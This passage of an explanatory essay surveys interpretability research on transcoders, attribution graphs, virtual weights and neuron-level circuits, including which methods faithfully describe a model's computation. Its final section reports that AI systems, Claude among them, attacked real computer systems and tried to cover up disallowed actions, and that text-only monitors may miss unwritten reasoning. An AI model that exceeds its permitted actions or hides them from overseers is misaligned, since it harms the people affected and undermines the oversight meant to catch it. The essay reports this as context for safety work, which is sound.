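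These results are somewhat weaker evidence than they look. With attention held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly certain to match the graph, because both are computed from the same fixed vectors, so only the indirect effects test the graph. In the case studies, the researchers also often changed whole groups of features, pushed them well beyond zero, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

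Ameisen and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement got worse with every further layer, and the error in size grew faster than the error in direction. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixing the normalisation scales causes much of the error in size. They say the circuits may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

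### What became of the input-invariant weights

Each attribution graph applies to only one prompt, a restriction that input-invariant weights were supposed to remove. Anthropic's team could still compute those weights, which they call virtual weights. For a CLT, the virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between, like the 1.0 in the example above. But millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, and the weights between features that never fire together cause interference. When the team listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that makes the 18-layer model name a game, many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

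They then took 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that never fired together. Some of these pairs might fire together in other text, so this result is only suggestive. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), also at Anthropic, later wrote in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

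The 2025 remedy was to reweight each connection by how the two features behave on real text. The result has the unwieldy name of target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For a source feature i and a target feature j with virtual weight V_ij:

TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

E stands for the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting each token in proportion to how strongly the target fires there. Two features with a virtual weight of 5 that never fire together score 0, because the fraction is 0, while a pair with a virtual weight of 0.5 and a fraction of 4 scores 2. When the team sorted the game feature's connections by this score, many more of them made sense.

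But the ranking now depends on the sample of text, as did the averages over sentences that transcoders were meant to replace. Golimblevskaia and colleagues criticise TWERA for this sensitivity. The fraction can also outweigh the weight, and many connections with tiny virtual weights ranked near the top. WeightLens, Golimblevskaia and colleagues' own method, relies on unusually large weights. It produced validated descriptions for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, but only 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. In 2026, researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread measured how individual virtual weights affected a trained transformer's loss. They found helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of sizes, which suggests that size alone is an unreliable guide.

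TWERA also misses inhibition. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people and things suppress them. If the suppression always works, the two kinds of feature never fire together, so even a weight of −5 between them scores 0 and the connection drops out of the ranking.

The best evidence that reweighting helps comes from image models. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained CLTs on vision transformers and multiplied each virtual weight by how often the two features fire together, a simpler correction than TWERA. For each of 50 image classes, they set the ten highest-scoring features to their average values. The accuracy of CLIP, one of the models, fell from 0.60 to 0.22. It fell only to 0.48 when they chose the features by raw weight, and to 0.50 when they chose by co-activation alone. So, at least in these models,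 the weights carry information that co-activation lacks, but they identify important features much better when combined with co-activation data.

In one case, Anthropic's researchers could read the raw weights. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights among these features were easy to interpret. For 36 + 59, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds features for sums ending in 5, while a parallel path estimates the answer's approximate size. Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, only the last digit of the answer changed, from 95 to 98.

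The weights in the addition study don't involve any averaging over text, but the choice of features depends on observed activations. The researchers removed most of the interference by picking features they had already seen fire on sums. This works for a narrow task with a complete list of inputs, but few tasks are like that. Ameisen and colleagues describe the goal of circuit research as interpretable units with connections that hold everywhere, and concede that their work offers "only […] a locally valid attribution graph".

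### Why the model looks at "Sally"

Fixing the attention patterns can also remove the most interesting part of a computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the attention heads attended to that word rather than the others.

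Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tackled this in July, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head's raw attention score depends on two positions, the one that is looking (the query) and the one it looks at (the key). If x_q and x_k are the residual streams at those positions, the score is

x_q · W_QK x_k

where W_QK is a fixed matrix for the head. Each stream is a sum of features plus a bias and an error, so the score splits into one term for each pair of query and key features. On the second "Aunt", the relevant heads were looking partly for any name and partly for the name of an aunt or uncle, and features on "Sally" matched both. Other heads had earlier carried the information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", only where these heads compute their attention scores, the model stopped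 repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

This explanation required replacing transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the team couldn't work out which heads carried an edge. With the SAEs, each edge spans only a single layer. However, attribution through the MLP layers is no longer linear and the edges may hold only for the prompt at hand, so the team gave up the property that had made transcoders attractive. The method also doesn't automatically identify why a head ignored the other positions, although positions compete for attention.

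### Open tools and a study of planning

Outside Anthropic, most researchers trace circuits with open software. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that builds and displays attribution graphs and lets users change features and rerun the model. It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, up from 2 billion in earlier open tools. Users can also run it in a browser through Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features. The library accepts both CLTs and per-layer transcoders, but at its release CLTs were available for only two small models because they are harder to train. Per-layer transcoders covered the Qwen-3 family from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses per-layer transcoders, on a Gemma model that takes both images and text.

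As a check, Hanna and colleagues repeated an Anthropic result on Gemma 2 2B. The model completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains features for Texas as an intermediate step. They strongly suppressed the Texas features, multiplying them by −4, and boosted the California features to ten times their usual strength. The most likely answer then became "Sacramento", the capital of California.

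Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen then used the library to study whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. In one task from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an", which requires it to already represent the word "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and its graphs contained features for the upcoming word. Switching these features off made the model less accurate on "an" cases but hardly affected its accuracy on "a", the more common article, which a model can produce by default. The effect became much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the planned word influences the article largely through intermediate features, which is consistent with the graphs.

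Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme early and builds the line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for another sound, and the larger Qwen-3 models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme fitted the new sound no better than the original line did, so the models had carried the rhyme forward without preparing the line for it.

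## 2026: do transcoders describe the model's own computation?

Input-invariant weights describe the language model only as far as the transcoders are mechanistically faithful, meaning that they compute their outputs the same way the MLP layers do. Matching outputs can't establish this because it tests only behaviour, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated the risk of unfaithfulness when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only has to describe what a layer's activations contain, while a transcoder has to model a computation, and there are usually several ways to compute the same thing, such as sorting a list.

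### The right output by the wrong steps

Olah's example is a small network that computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on this network normally learns the same solution. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, so that it made up about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature for that input, although the original network uses the same computation for it as for any other. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for three.

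Suppose the new feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three places. On the input (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. On (1, 1, 0.5), the original network gives (1, 1, 0.5), but this feature alone gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

The difference can be detected at (1, 1, 1) from the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. In the original network, each output depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the memorising feature, every output depends on all three inputs, and the Jacobian is all ones. The outputs are identical, but the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is only 0.58. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians to the training loss, the memorising feature disappeared. The work concerns a toy network, and he describes it as very preliminary.

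Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong more easily, because their features can write directly to later layers and skip those in between. The short Copenhagen path in Anthropic's 2025 work was already a reason to suspect this. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues confirmed it for a network whose true circuit they knew because they had set the weights by hand. The network takes four inputs and decides whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the two results.

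A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The real network can't produce the answer without its single second-layer neuron, so the CLT's one-step circuit is wrong. Per-layer transcoders, which can't skip a layer, recovered the second step.

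The sparsity penalty causes this. In CLTs like Anthropic's, the penalty on an active feature grows with the length of its decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write with length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Training therefore favours early features that write to many layers, whether or not the model computes something in between.

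Lange and colleagues found signs of the same bias in real models. In CLTs for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features per token as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the CLT's top prediction came from the first two layers.

They also compared the two kinds of transcoder on the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The CLT's graph looked like pure memorisation. The per-layer graph also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed the prediction to "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up, so Gemma seems to use the general features. But nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, and the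 researchers concede that the CLT, rather than the per-layer transcoders, might be right about this passage.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit built from the model's own neurons avoids the problem because it involves no second network that could be unfaithful. Researchers had mostly ruled this out because they thought neuron circuits would be too large and too hard to read. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged the assumption about size in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

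The researchers tested circuits on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should give a higher probability to "like" than to "likes". To evaluate a circuit, they set each neuron outside the circuit to that neuron's average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

Two changes made the circuits small. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer, right after the nonlinearity, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They also changed the attribution method. Integrated Gradients, the usual choice, averages gradients over a series of steps between two inputs, which is slow and often noisy. Their method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. Besides fixing the attention patterns and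 normalisation scales, as attribution graphs do, it fixes the nonlinear part of each neuron, so that everything else is linear. A neuron's score is then

(activation on this input − activation on the contrasting input) × gradient

where the contrasting input has a singular subject instead of a plural one, or the reverse.

With this method, roughly a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect results. These circuits were about as sparse as circuits of SAE features. The team also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps of the Dallas–Austin task, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. However, RelP's scores still depend on the input, and the benchmark compared neurons with SAEs, so it did not show what transcoders add.

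### Neurons inside transcoders

In October, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski studied that question in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They compared 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons those transcoders replace.

Neurons in these models are slightly more complicated than the ReLU kind. Each takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second sum u, and outputs σ(g) · u, where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. The output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the researchers treat the two signs as separate units. When a neuron is strongly active, it responds to approximately one direction in the stream:

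positive side: w_up + w_gate

negative side: w_up − w_gate

Here w_gate and w_up are the weight vectors that produce g and u. The two directions serve as the neuron's encoder vectors, and its output weights, with the matching sign, serve as its decoder vector. A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron.

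Neuron features are a minority of each transcoder's features, but they fire far more often than the rest. At the 0.7 threshold, they made up 43 to 59 per cent of feature activations in the second half of the model for nine of the 13 transcoders, and 14 to 35 per cent for the other four. They are usually less common in early layers. In attribution graphs, they accounted for at least about 40 per cent of late-layer nodes for every transcoder tested.

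Neuron features also seem to capture computation that the model uses. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features for these neurons in three transcoders, and removing those features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. In this case the transcoders found parts that the model uses, but a researcher could have obtained the same parts without training anything.

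The other half of the activations matters more for the case for transcoders. To test whether those features also reflect the layer's computation, the researchers compared Jacobians, as Olah had proposed. A transcoder's Jacobian on a given token is a sum over its active features, each contributing the product of its decoder and encoder vectors:

J = Σ dᵢ eᵢᵀ

The sum can therefore be split into neuron features and the remaining features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and the remaining features only about 0.05. Across six Gemma transcoders, an equal number of the most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder in late layers.

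Neurons have an advantage in this test because the MLP layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. Olah also warns against expecting a perfect match, since superposition should add small effects to the Jacobian that aren't worth modelling. But a feature that faithfully combined several neurons should still raise the score, and the non-neuron features together barely raised it.

The retraining test asks whether a transcoder finds the same features twice. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and called a feature stable if the other run contained one with closely matching encoder and decoder vectors. For transcoders that keep the 64 strongest features on each token, again at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they counted:

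| Features in the transcoder | Stable | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Going from 256,000 features to a million added fewer than 2,000 stable ones, bringing the total to 22,000. That total is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer with each sign counted separately, but fewer than half of the stable features are neuron features.

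A result in the appendix is harder to reconcile with the abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP layer. Transcoders with JumpReLU thresholds, like most of the 13 in the study, had about 67,000 stable features when trained with 262,000 features, but only 13,000 neuron features. The researchers do not explain the other stable features. In the transcoders that keep a fixed number of features, many non-neuron features had barely moved from their random starting directions during training, so some of the instability may come from the training procedure rather than from a lack of anything else to find. The retraining test is good evidence against one common type of transcoder but much weaker evidence against transcoders in general.

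### What transcoders still do better

Transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately than a small set of neurons does. Anthropic reported in 2025 that transcoders also preserve the model's predictions better than thresholded neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result, then reversed it by training a linear map to correct the output of the strongest neurons. With this map, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original predictions than they did with transcoders, although the reconstruction error remained substantially higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the map's training loss included a penalty for changing the predictions.

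Transcoder features are clearly better than neurons at detecting very specific concepts. One test used 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and compared the single feature and the single neuron that best detected each pair in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the pair in 75.6 per cent of cases, against almost none for neurons. The result depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. For Qwen 3 4B the figure was 21.7 per cent with a training method that encourages features at several levels of detail, and 2.6 per cent without it. On 113 broader classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best transcoder feature in all eight models.

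In one case study, three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B respond when the model translates the Russian word for "red", but each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder's features each combine two to four neurons, and some represent only red. More generally, neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged only by their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when judged over their full range. In 2024, a handful of transcoder features had already explained GPT-2 Small's "greater-than" behaviour better than the same number of neurons.

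In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, so a researcher could trace more of the output back to the prompt. However, transcoders that keep a fixed number of features scored lower than neurons.

The study does not directly answer whether the model itself uses features like "social security" or "red", and it states that this remains uncertain. The Jacobian test covers only the effects of very small changes to the input, so a feature could fail the test and still correctly predict the effect of a large intervention. The main results also come from dense base models, which have had no chat training and in which every token passes through the whole MLP layer. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many smaller MLPs.

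The only result for CLTs is preliminary and comes from two small models. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any one neuron. The researchers see this as a hint that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but the hint is weak because a feature that correctly summarised a computation spread over several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

### The return to neurons

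Other researchers went further that autumn and argued that neurons had been readable all along. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. According to Cammarata, many jobs that seem unrelated grew out of one another during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

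In 2023, the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The contrast is large, but that was a tiny one-layer model, and the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the figure a rough indication rather than a precise measurement.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers, though all come from one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the team set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations to zero on every pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which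 makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, the team switched off a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, which undid 73 per cent of the damage they considered recoverable.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied within weeks with tests of 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons a model has to keep falls as size increases, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Small circuits like the one for subject-verb agreement may therefore be easy to find while a complete account of even one token involves a very large number of neurons.

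In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards "John" both when it fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it fires for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron looks polysemantic. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This does not rule out that a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions.

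A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

While researchers debated which components a circuit should be built from, two of the leading teams were moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Google DeepMind's team was the first, when Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Neel Nanda also co-wrote the 2024 transcoder paper.

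Anthropic's interpretability team, which had developed CLTs and attribution graphs, described a similar change on December 3, 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had mainly tried to understand models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

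The reasons are largely practical. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Researchers had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while tools that translate internal activity into text were improving faster. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
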